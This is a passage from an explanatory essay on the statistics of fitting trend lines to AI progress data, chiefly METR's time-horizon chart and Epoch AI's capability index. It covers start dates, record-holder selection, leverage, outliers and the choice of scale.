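# Fitting trends to AI progress data after the fact: start dates, curve shapes and tests for a break

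## What is being fitted, and why fitting after the fact misleads

Claims about the pace of progress in artificial intelligence usually rest on a trend line. An analyst gives each AI model a score, plots the scores against release dates and fits a curve through the points. The analyst then uses the slope of the curve to claim that progress is steady, speeding up or levelling off. Each series has a few dozen models at most, and the analyst has usually seen the scores before choosing the curve.

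The best-known chart of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It plots each model's time horizon, the length of task (measured in human working time) that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Researchers have read this chart in three ways.

One reading is that growth is a steady exponential. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A second reading is that growth has sped up. When METR (2026) re-measured models on a larger set of tasks, the doubling time was 196 days since 2019, 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also finds that several measures clearly accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024. Developers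 train these models to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. A third reading is that a plateau is coming. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to fifteen frontier models from METR's data and found that its steepest point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

METR has since added much longer tasks in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, and gives the original chart a doubling time of four months. The original paper gave seven months. Four months is about right for the later fit to models released since 2023, so the news item repeats that fit's number without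 its start date.

### How METR and Epoch AI score a model

METR starts by timing people on tasks. For the 2025 paper it assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take seconds. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a program for testing trading strategies takes eight hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and METR took the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview, the METR researcher David Rein explains that METR chose this mean because some people take many times longer than others, and the slowest would dominate an ordinary average. For 21 tasks METR had no timings and used its researchers' estimates.

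Each model then tries each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer. METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped function that stays between 0 and 1, which it fits separately for each model:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and the fit estimates h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. β sets how sharply the success rate falls around that length. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model in the 2025 paper, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, and the 80% horizon, read from the same curve, was about 15 minutes. Both horizons are measured in human working time, not the model's. AI agents are typically several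 times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) disputes parts of this procedure, which gives one number per model to plot against release date.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for a model, needs no human timings. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test problems, separates models only in the middle of its range. Weak models all score near 0% and strong ones all score near 100%, so no single benchmark can cover many years of progress. Ho and colleagues therefore assume that each model has one capability number, and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. Leaving aside marks gained by guessing, the expected result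 is again a logistic curve:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

A statistical fit then finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores together, which cover around 40 benchmarks and 200 models. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, because other models link the tests they took.

The two formulas are similar, but METR fixes the difficulty of a task in advance, from human working time, whereas Epoch AI infers the difficulty of a benchmark from how models perform on it. As a result, the ECI has no natural unit or zero. For example, adding ten to every capability and every difficulty leaves each predicted score unchanged. Analysts therefore fit straight lines to the ECI itself and report progress in points per year, while for the time horizon they fit straight lines to its logarithm and report progress in doublings.

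### Straight lines and doubling times

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. In symbols, h(t) = h₀ × e^(bt), where h₀ is the starting value and b the growth rate. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

ln h(t) = ln h₀ + b × t

which is the equation of a straight line with slope b. On a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor, exponential growth is therefore a straight line. Growth faster than any fixed doubling time allows bends upward, and slowing growth bends downward. The doubling time T is the time in which e^(bT) reaches 2, so

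T = ln 2 / b ≈ 0.693 / b

The 2025 paper's doubling time of 212 days corresponds to a slope of 0.00327 per day, or about 1.19 per year, which makes horizons 3.3 times as long each year. Its 95% confidence interval was 171 to 249 days, which corresponds to 4.4-fold to 2.8-fold growth a year. A doubling time of 131 days corresponds to a slope of 1.93 per year and almost sevenfold growth a year.

Analysts usually find the slope with least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. Because the distances are squared, a point far from the line affects the fit much more than a point close to it, so a single odd model at the start or end of a short series can tilt the whole line.

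### Researcher degrees of freedom

None of this determines which points the analyst should include or which curve to draw through them. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) called such choices researcher degrees of freedom, meaning defensible decisions that can each change the result. In their field, experimental psychology, a finding conventionally counts as statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. They worried that this 5% holds only when the researcher has fixed the analysis beforehand.

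They simulated 15,000 experiments for each scenario, using random numbers that contained no real effect. A fixed analysis should find a false effect in 5% of them. A researcher who can report either of two outcome measures, or their average, finds one in 9.5%. The rate is 7.7% if the researcher can collect ten more observations per group when a first test finds no significant effect, 11.7% if they can choose to control for gender, and 12.6% if they can drop one of three experimental conditions. With all four options available, it is 60.7%.

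They also demonstrated this with real people. Twenty undergraduates listened either to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or to an instrumental track. The accurately reported results showed that, after an adjustment for their fathers' ages, those who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger according to their birth dates, a statistically significant difference.

Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that an honest researcher who runs only one analysis can have the same problem as someone who tries analyses until one works. This happens if different data would have led the researcher to a different and equally reasonable analysis, because the error rate depends on all the analyses the researcher might have run. Gelman and Loken therefore regret the spread of the phrase "researcher degrees of freedom", since people who know that they ran only one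 test conclude that it cannot apply to them.

On METR's chart, for example, Kwa and colleagues noticed that two recent models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lay above the long-run line. They suggested that growth might have sped up in 2024, but added that the gap was hard to distinguish from noise. Had the two models landed below the line, the natural question would have been whether growth had slowed. In either case, the position of the points suggests which change to look for, even without a deliberate search.

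The choices in an AI trend multiply quickly. The options below are all ones that a competent analyst could defend:

| Choice | Options | Number | Analyses so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 2019, 2022, 2023, 2024, 2025 | 5 | 5 |
| Which models count | all; only those that set a record; one developer's; reasoning models only | 4 | 20 |
| Curve shape | straight line, exponential, hyperbola, quadratic on a log scale, one S-curve, product of two S-curves, spline, two straight lines with a break | 8 | 160 |
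| Outliers | keep all; drop those beyond a set distance; give them less weight | 3 | 480 |

Using the 80% horizon as well as the 50% horizon would double the total to 960. By comparison, the January 2026 release contained new estimates for 14 models, 11 of them at the frontier.

Some of the 480 combinations are unworkable. For example, there are too few record-setting models since 2025 to fit a flexible spline. The 480 are also far from independent, since they share most of their data. Suppose growth had run at one constant rate, and an analyst tested for a change of rate in all 480 ways at the 5% level. On average, 24 of the tests would show a change. Because the tests overlap, these false alarms would cluster. Most data sets would produce few or none, but an occasional one would produce dozens, which would seem to confirm each other.

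Analysts do make different choices in practice. For 2024 alone, Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time at 104 days, while ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at around 185 days, also on METR's tasks. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) projects METR's data to 2030 using only the 10 of 32 models with "gpt" in their names. This is an imperfect way to follow one developer, because it excludes OpenAI's o1 and o3 but includes gpt-oss-120b, a model the company released for others to run themselves.

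Some of these choices, however, hardly matter. Kwa and colleagues found that their slope barely changed when they weighted the tasks differently or replaced ordinary least squares with a weighted version. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the human task times in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, although a systematic error in those times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The 61% from psychology also doesn't carry over directly, because Simmons and colleagues simulated a search for an effect where there was none, whereas no choice in the table would make the rise in time horizons since 2019 disappear. Claims about whether the slope has changed, when, and by how much are more vulnerable to these choices.

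### Description, explanation and forecast

Whether a choice does harm also depends on how the analyst uses the curve. One use is to summarise what happened. "Horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025" can be a fair summary even if growth was faster in some of those years than in others, much as an average speed is a fair summary of a journey with traffic jams.

Explaining a trend takes more than fitting a curve, because curves with different causes can pass through the same points. Epoch AI links the acceleration it finds to reasoning models, though it warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check. Ge and colleagues also give reasoning models a central place, but they argue that these models supplied a second wave of growth just as the first was running out, and that this wave will also flatten unless a new breakthrough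 follows. They concede that data alone cannot rule out either an exponential or a plateau. Favoring one cause over another requires other evidence, such as a comparison of models with and without reasoning training.

Forecasts are the most sensitive to the choice of trend, because small differences in slope compound. In the January 2026 release, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes. Five more doublings would take it to roughly a working month of 167 hours. That would take about two years and eight months at the 2019 trend's doubling time of 196 days, but less than fifteen months at the post-2024 doubling time of 89 days. An analyst can reasonably pick either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the post-2023 rate because that is when people have applied frontier AI to research. This is a sensible reason to prefer that rate for describing the period,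 but it does not show that the rate will last.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a researcher now at METR, describes a January 2026 forecast of the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra raised the median guess to 24 because recent growth might have been faster. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra already thought the forecast was much too low. Cotra also noted that METR's estimate was very noisy, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

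A curve can fit past data and still miss what comes next. A simple S-curve like the one Ge and colleagues drew levels off at twice its height at the steepest point, here June 2025. METR's estimates at the time for the leading models on either side of that date, o3 and Grok 4, were 94 and 109 minutes, which puts the ceiling between three and four hours. Even the bottom of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is above that. Ge and colleagues drew the curve to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not as a forecast of their own. METR avoids such curves because, until growth visibly slows, small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings.

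## The start date, the choice of models and outliers

An analyst who fits a trend must first decide where the data begin. An invented series shows how much this matters. Suppose a capability, counted in doublings since the first measurement, takes these values at yearly intervals: 0, 1.5, 3, 4.5, 6, 7.5, 10.5 and 13.5. It grows by 1.5 doublings a year for five years, then by 3 a year for two years, with no noise at all. Least squares gives these results:

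| Points used | Slope (doublings per year) | Doubling time | Implied growth over the next two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 1.84 | 6.5 months | 13 times |
| Last five | 2.25 | 5.3 months | 23 times |
| Last three | 3.00 | 4.0 months | 64 times |

The doubling times differ by a factor of 1.6, but two years ahead the forecasts differ by a factor of five.

The true doubling time was eight months at first and four months later, so the doubling time given by a single line through all eight points is wrong for every year. The line still fits well, with an R² (the share of the variation that the line accounts for) of 0.97. Almost any steadily rising series gives a high R². The R² of at least 0.96 that Kwa and colleagues reported for METR's exponential trend is therefore weak evidence that the rate was constant.

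The long line also ends 1.25 doublings below the newest point. The 13-fold growth in the table comes from starting at the newest point and applying the line's slope. Reading the forecast off the line gives only 5.4 times the newest value.

### METR's doubling times by start date

Kwa and colleagues first collected data on two models from 2023 and seven from 2024, using tasks of a minute or longer. The horizon doubled about every six months across all nine models, but about every three months across the 2024 models alone. They concluded that no extrapolation from such data would be robust. They then wrote 66 very short tasks, some of which take people less than two seconds, so they could measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and start the trend in 2019.

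The table shows how METR's doubling times, in days, have since depended on the start date. The last row comes from the newsletter *AGI Progress Journal*, which relayed METR's figures after the release of Claude Opus 4.6.

| Data | From 2019 | From 2023 | From 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, March 2025 | 212 | 191 | 104 |
| METR, original tasks, models to late 2025 | 196 | 165 | 109 |
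| METR, Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | 196 | 131 | 89 |
| *AGI Progress Journal*, February 2026 | 183 | 123 | – |

In every row, a later start gives a faster trend. In the January 2026 release, Time Horizon 1.1, horizons grow 3.6-fold, 7-fold or 17-fold a year, depending on which of the three start dates is used. The newsletter compared the 123-day doubling time with an earlier figure of 165 days and reported a drop of 43 days, but the earlier figure came from the old tasks. On the new tasks, the drop was only eight days.

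Changing the tasks can affect a trend as much as changing the start date. METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days (interval 129 to 211) to 131 days (interval 107 to 161). The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the new trend measures a slightly different quantity.

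The blog post *METR Time Horizons* summed up the January release as growth of "10x per year". This comes from a doubling time of 3.5 months, the midpoint of two trends with different start dates: four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and three months for models from 2025 alone. METR's release contains no fit to 2025 alone. Its fits starting in 2023 and 2024 gave 4.3 and 2.9 months, so the post seems to have labelled each trend a year too late. Doubling every four months means eightfold growth a year, and doubling every three months means sixteenfold.

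Estimates by calendar year also vary. In August 2025 ryan_greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 so far in 2025, whereas Kwa and colleagues found 104 days for 2024. The two figures for 2024 probably differ because the calculations include different models. GPT-4 1106, released in November 2023, had a horizon of 8.6 minutes, and o1, released thirteen months later, had one of 39 minutes, which works out to one doubling every 180 days. A line through the 2024 models alone is much steeper because it leaves out GPT-4 1106 and the six months in which nothing clearly beat it, and begins with models such as GPT-4o, which reached only 9.2 minutes in May.

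The same comparison of record holders, from o1 to GPT-5 at 138 minutes, gives a doubling time of 135 days for 2025. This figure depends on only two measurements. METR's interval for GPT-5 ran from 68 to 281 minutes, and with o1 held fixed, those limits correspond to doubling times of 308 and 86 days. This range somewhat exaggerates the uncertainty, because an unusually easy set of tasks would have raised both models' scores.

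### When to use a long or a short window

The case for a long window is partly arithmetic. If the points scatter independently around a straight line with standard deviation s, the standard error of the slope is

s / √Σ(t − t̄)²

where t is the date of each point and t̄ is the average date. Dates far from the average add most to the sum, so a longer window improves precision quickly. In the invented series, the sum is 42 for all eight years and 2 for the last three, which makes the standard error 4.6 times as large in the short fit. If each point carried a random error of half a doubling, two standard errors either side would give 6.0 to 7.1 months for the long window and 3.2 to 5.2 months for the short one.

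A long window also makes it harder to pick a convenient start date. An analyst who uses all of METR's data must start with GPT-2, the oldest model in it, but one who wants a recent trend can start with almost any release since 2023. *AGI Progress Journal* calculated a doubling time of 45.5 days for the six months before February 2026. At that rate, horizons would become about 260 times as long in a year.

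However, the formula assumes that one rate held throughout. If the rate changed, a long window gives a precise estimate of an average of different rates, like the 6.5 months in the invented series. There are good reasons to doubt that AI models since 2019 form a single series. GPT-2 could take in too little text at once to work with METR's agent software, so Kwa and colleagues simply gave it a score of zero on all the longer tasks. Recent models have been trained to carry out long sequences of actions, which Kwa and colleagues suggested as a possible cause of faster growth since 2024.

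The method of measurement changed along the series too. The horizons of the earliest models depend on the very short tasks, which METR staff timed with a special web tool. Outside contractors timed most of the longer tasks. Success rates jump at the boundary between the two groups. Some of the short tasks are multiple-choice questions that a model can guess correctly a quarter of the time, and METR's formula does not adjust for guessing. Kwa and colleagues say this affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and does not meaningfully change their results.

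They also checked whether the early models were distorting the trend. They fitted a line to only the 2023–2025 models and the longer tasks, and when extended backwards it came close to the earlier models. Its doubling time was 191 days, against 212 for the whole period. In a later version of the paper, which added o3, the two figures were 172 and 207 days. The gap had widened but was still within the margin of error, so the long window was a reasonable choice in early 2025. But the January 2026 figures are much further apart, at 131 and 196 days, and the interval for the fit from 2023 (107 to 161 days) excludes the long-run figure.

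A long window is the right choice for describing the whole period or for forecasting many years ahead, since training methods will probably change again over that time. For forecasting the next year or so, a short window is better if the analyst has a reason for the start date that is independent of the chart. The spread of training for long tasks is such a reason, but it may also limit how long the faster rate lasts. Kwa and colleagues warned that such training could give a one-time boost. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once such training takes up a large share of computing power and developers can no longer expand it so quickly.

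Forecasts for the end of 2026 vary widely with the trend's start date. The leading model in January had a horizon of about five hours. Counting from that model's release in November 2025 and using the January doubling times, the trend from 2019 gives about 20 hours at the end of 2026, the trend from 2023 about 40, and the trend from 2024 about 115. Cotra's forecast of 24 hours was close to the long-run trend. Claude Opus 4.6 was above all three lines in February, but its wide interval included all three. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable on the tasks it used to fit the trends, so those tasks could not have shown which trend was right.

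### Fitting only the record holders

METR fits its trend to a frontier series, made up of models that each beat every earlier one. Selecting only these record holders changes the statistics, but it suits a question about the best available AI. A fit to all models would also reflect how many small, cheap ones developers chose to release.

A frontier series includes only models that set a record, so it can only rise. If no model sets one for six months, the series has a gap rather than a run of flat scores. A straight line fitted to the series depends on the length of that gap, but it gives no weight to the models that didn't set a record.

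Small differences in measured horizon can determine which models enter a series of record holders. In Time Horizon 1.1, GPT-4 1106 has a horizon of 3.6 minutes and the first GPT-4 has 3.5, so the newer model holds the record by six seconds, although both uncertainty intervals run from 1.6 to about 7 minutes. According to *AGI Progress Journal*, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 390 minutes in February 2026, just under GPT-5.2's 394. It therefore did not enter the series, while Claude Opus 4.6, released on the same day, entered with an initial estimate of 870 minutes.

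Lucky scores enter more easily than unlucky ones. Imagine ten models of exactly equal ability, released one after another and measured with independent errors. The first sets a record automatically, the second has a one in two chance of beating it, the third a one in three chance of beating both, and so on. The expected number of records is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10 ≈ 2.9

If ten models had the same true ability, measurement error alone would make about three of them appear as a rising frontier. On average, the best of the ten scores would be 1.54 standard errors above the true ability. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5, from 170 to 729 minutes, corresponds to a standard error of about half a doubling. With errors of that size, luck alone would make the record time horizon about 1.7 times too long.

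This is an upper estimate for METR's data. Kwa and colleagues point out that errors are highly correlated between models, because all of them attempt the same tasks. A shared error moves the whole series up or down without helping any one model set a record. A constant amount of luck does not change the slope either. The slope becomes too steep if luck grows over time, because more models compete for the record or the measurements get noisier. At the same standard error, going from three equal competitors to ten raises the expected best score by about a third of a doubling, which is negligible over seven years but not over one.

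Successive points in a frontier series are also dependent. After a lucky record, the next model must be better or luckier to enter the series. The usual standard error formula treats the points as independent, so the intervals it gives are too narrow. Epoch AI repeats its analysis on four versions of its data, each prepared differently, which at least shows whether the result depends on the preparation.

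A series can also miss record holders. METR has limited capacity and warns that its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models. The May 2026 version had no estimates for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. If METR skips a model that would have set a record, the frontier looks flat for a while and the next measured model looks like a larger jump. In January 2026 METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. It left out some that were far below the frontier when they came out and some that were no longer available. It kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in the trend that starts in 2019, because re-estimating them would have needed large changes to its software.

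### Leverage and outliers

Points at the two ends of a series affect the slope most. Statisticians measure this with leverage, which shows how far the fitted line moves at a given date when the point at that date moves by one unit. For a straight line through n points, it is

leverage = 1/n + (t − t̄)² / Σ(t − t̄)²

In the invented eight-point series, the leverage is 0.42 for the first and last points and 0.13 for the middle ones. In a fit to only the last three points, it is 0.83 for the first and last. If the newest value were one doubling too high, correcting it would lengthen the doubling time from 6.5 to 6.8 months in the eight-point fit, but from 4.0 to 4.8 months in the three-point fit.

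GPT-2 has unusually high leverage in METR's trend. It came out in February 2019, more than a year before GPT-3, while most of the other models in the 2025 paper date from 2023 or later. Its leverage, calculated from the release dates, is slightly above one half, about three times the average. If METR had found GPT-2's horizon to be half as long, the doubling time would have been about 200 days instead of 212. Kwa and colleagues report that removing the zeros assumed for GPT-2 on the longer tasks hardly matters, but this tests only that assumption. The fit that starts in 2023 is a better test of GPT-2's influence because it leaves the model out.

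Leverage also helps to explain why the new tasks changed METR's trend from 2023 much more than its trend from 2019. The two GPT-4 versions are at the left end of the fit from 2023, so lowering their scores makes that line steeper. METR had carried over the old scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which are at the left end of the fit from 2019.

The newest model, at the right end of the data, has high leverage and the least certain score. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and estimated the rest. It first put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours, but by early March had lowered this to about 12 hours after correcting a mistake in its fitting procedure. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 320 minutes. Depending on where the true horizon of Opus 4.6 lies in its interval, the two models imply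 anything from no growth to a doubling every three weeks. Readers of *METR Time Horizons* noted that Opus 4.6 was roughly in line with earlier models on the chart of 80% horizons, which suggests that noise explains part of the jump.

One remedy is to give uncertain points less weight. Kwa and colleagues found that this made little difference in 2025. It could matter more now, because the upper limit of the estimate for Opus 4.6 was more than twelve times the lower limit, compared with about three times for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest model in their paper.

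Dropping outliers is riskier. A common rule removes any point more than two standard errors from the fitted line, after allowing for its leverage. In the invented series, the rule removes the last point, which is 2.03 standard errors from the line. The remaining seven points have a doubling time of 7.2 months. Applying the rule again removes the new last point, at 2.24 standard errors, and with it the remaining evidence of the acceleration. The six points left lie exactly on a line with a doubling time of eight months.

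A point is an outlier only relative to an assumed curve. A point above a straight line may be a bad measurement or the first sign of a change, and an analyst cannot tell which from its distance to the line. It is safer to remove a point for a reason unrelated to the trend, such as a scoring error or a model that exploited a flaw in the tasks, and to report the slope with and without it.

### The precedent of training compute

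A similar dispute arose over training compute, the number of calculations that developers use to train a model. In *AI and Compute* (2018), Amodei and Hernandez of OpenAI found that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Their chart ran from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that learned to play Go. Compute rose about 300,000-fold between them, or 18 doublings in a little over five years.

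*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) examined 123 systems over a much longer period. It excluded outliers and split the data into eras. Compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. The paper fitted a separate line to a group of large-scale systems from late 2015 onwards. These used 10 to 100 times as much compute as the others, but their compute doubled only about every ten months.

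If a trend line runs from ordinary systems in 2012 to very large ones in 2017, the jump between the two groups looks like steady growth. A 100-fold jump accounts for 6.6 of OpenAI's 18 doublings. Without it, fewer than 12 remain, and the doubling time rises from 3.4 to about 5.4 months, close to the six months that Sevilla and colleagues found for the period since 2010.

Later data fit the slower rates better. Kwa and colleagues estimated that compute for leading language models grew 10,000-fold or more between GPT-2 and early 2025. A doubling time of 3.4 months would have produced almost three-million-fold growth over those six years. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that frontier training compute had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, doubling every five to six months.

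## The vertical axis and what counts as acceleration

Capability has no agreed unit, unlike training compute, where a doubling means the same thing in 2012 as in 2022. An analyst who plots capability must therefore choose a scale, and that choice can determine whether the trend bends.

Suppose models released a year apart score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so progress is steady. If we square the scores, they become 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, and progress speeds up. If we instead take their base-2 logarithms, they become 0, 1, 1.6, 2 and 2.3, and progress slows down. The models stay in the same order in both cases because squares and logarithms are monotone transformations of positive numbers, meaning that a higher original score always gives a higher new score.

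In symbols, let x(t) be the original score and y = g(x) the new one. The bend in the new trend is

y″ = g′(x) × x″ + g″(x) × (x′)²

The first term comes from any bend in the original trend and the second from the change of scale. If the original trend is straight, x″ is zero and the scale alone produces the bend. With the right choice of g, an analyst can straighten any smooth trend that always rises. A claim of acceleration therefore needs an interval scale, one on which equal steps mean equal gains. Degrees Celsius are an example for temperature. Converting them to Fahrenheit adds no bend to a trend because the conversion is linear, so g″ is zero.

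Some claims about progress don't need an interval scale. If one developer matches another's scores six months later, the lag is six months on every scale. A sharp break is also fairly robust to the choice of scale. If the slope doubles on one date, it doubles on that date under any smooth rescaling g, because g′ is the same just before and just after. But analysts estimate the two slopes from a year or more of data on either side, and over that much time the choice of scale can greatly affect the comparison.

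### Whether any measure of AI has equal steps

Equal gains in a benchmark score do not represent equal improvements in a model. Going from 10% to 20% may take a small improvement or a large one, depending on how many questions of each difficulty the benchmark includes.

The ECI avoids this problem by assuming a logistic curve, but the measured size of an improvement then depends on that curve. On a benchmark with a slope of one, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Another S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well but space the models differently. Many of the benchmarks published since 2024 test mathematics, coding and long chains of reasoning, at which reasoning models are especially good, so the index could have risen faster partly because the tests changed.

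The time horizon has a natural unit, but this does not settle which increases count as equal. METR estimates time horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Measured in hours, this increase is larger than all the progress before it. Measured in doublings, it is a little over one, while the increase from GPT-3.5, which Understanding AI puts at about 30 seconds, to Opus 4.5 is more than nine. Doublings seem the more sensible unit, but the time people need for a task may grow exponentially with its difficulty, since a problem slightly beyond someone's skills can take weeks instead of hours. In that case, a steady gain in ability would produce an exponential rise in time horizons.

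The rise also depends on how METR's task lengths are distributed. They range from about one second to just under 30 hours, or nearly 17 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly across those doublings, each doubling would contain about 6% of them, and a model that solved another 6% would double its horizon. *How to game the METR plot* shows that this is close to what happens, because a model's overall success rate and the distribution of task lengths are enough to recover the exponential trend, without knowing which tasks the model solved. A commenter replied that many other success curves also produce an exponential trend, so it does not come from the logistic formula. Both points can be true, because the trend depends on measuring tasks by human time but not on the exact curve.

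The best defence of these scales is that they can be useful without equal steps if trends on them predict well. Someone who wants to know when models will complete month-long software tasks can extend a straight line on METR's logarithmic chart and check it against later measurements, without assuming that every doubling is an equal gain in ability. A median forecast that is too low in hours is also too low in doublings or any other unit. This defence works for claims such as "horizons on METR's tasks have doubled faster since 2023", but not for the claim that AI ability in general has accelerated, because no later measurement could show which scale was right.

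### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, published in October 2026, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian test this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replace the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve f, which all the models share:

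log-odds of success = ability − β × f(log₂ t)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The estimated curve is close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For AI models, a half-hour task in METR's suite is typically not much harder than a two-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

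Nguyen and Fithian tested the curve by dividing the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitting it to four groups and predicting the results on the fifth, and repeating this for each group. Their estimates were more accurate than those of the straight-line version on all 12 measures. Much of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new horizon estimates for these models fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

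An invented example shows how a flat stretch affects a trend. Suppose that models gain two units of ability a year, and that each doubling of the horizon takes one unit outside the stretch and 0.2 units inside it. Horizons then double every six months until they reach two minutes. The stretch from 2 to 30 minutes contains 3.9 doublings, which would take almost two years at the earlier rate, but models cross it in under five months. Horizons then return to doubling every six months. An analyst whose data ended at 30 minutes would see a sharp acceleration, although ability had grown at a constant rate.

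The leading models were in this range in 2023 and 2024. GPT-4 entered it in March 2023 at about 4 minutes, GPT-4o had reached 9 minutes by May 2024, and o1 left it in December 2024 at 39 minutes. From GPT-4o to o1, the time horizon doubled about every 100 days, so the flat stretch may explain METR's fast 2024 trend.

However, it probably explains little of the break on METR's published chart. METR fits a straight line through the flat stretch, so its estimates depend on a model's results across the whole suite. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their estimates of ability and compared them with METR's horizons for the leading models, the two series were almost identical, with an R² of 0.996. METR's chart is therefore very nearly a chart of ability as Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model defines it, and a bend in the chart reflects a change in how fast that ability rose. The misleading burst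 in the invented example would appear in horizons converted through the curved f, which METR does not use.

The dates are also evidence against this explanation. From GPT-4 to o1, horizons doubled about every 190 days, which is close to the long-run rate, although the two estimates come from different versions of the task suite. If the flat stretch had caused the acceleration, growth should have slowed once models were past it, but from o1 to GPT-5 the doubling time was 135 days.

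Another possible cause is that METR combines very short tasks with longer ones. A long task usually requires many steps to go right. If a model's reliability on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a ten-step task rises from 35% to 60%. Steady progress could therefore look faster once models reach the longer tasks. But METR found that dropping the very short tasks changed its horizons by less than 10%, so this effect is probably small among recent models.

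### Errors that tilt the trend and errors that shift it

That result comes from a March 2026 note in which METR examined its own modelling assumptions, partly because a fitting mistake had inflated its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. The fit had included regularisation, a penalty that in this case favoured shallow success curves over steep ones. Removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less.

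The shape assumed for the success curve can make a model's 50% horizon fall even when its results improve. METR altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from twelve hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. The logistic formula predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few such failures make the fitted curve much shallower. Because the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the other end, the shallow curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the failures on easy tasks makes the curve steeper, which lowers the 50% horizon and raises the 80% horizon.

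METR (2026) explained in a January note on the limits of its method that the 50% and 80% horizons come from the same two-parameter curve, and that better results on hard tasks can even lower the 80% figure. The 80% horizon is therefore not an independent check on the 50% horizon.

The March note tried several other defensible choices. Most of them lowered the horizons of the newest models:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizons |
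|---|---|
| Remove the mistaken penalty | recent models down by up to 20%, older models less affected |
| Use other reasonable success curves | recent models down by up to 35% |
| Leave out publicly available tasks | Opus 4.6 down by 40%, most others within 5–10% |
| Cap all task lengths at eight hours | recent models down by 10–15%, older models less affected |
| Correct for noise in human times | Opus 4.6 down by roughly 25–40%, little effect on models before Opus 4.5 |

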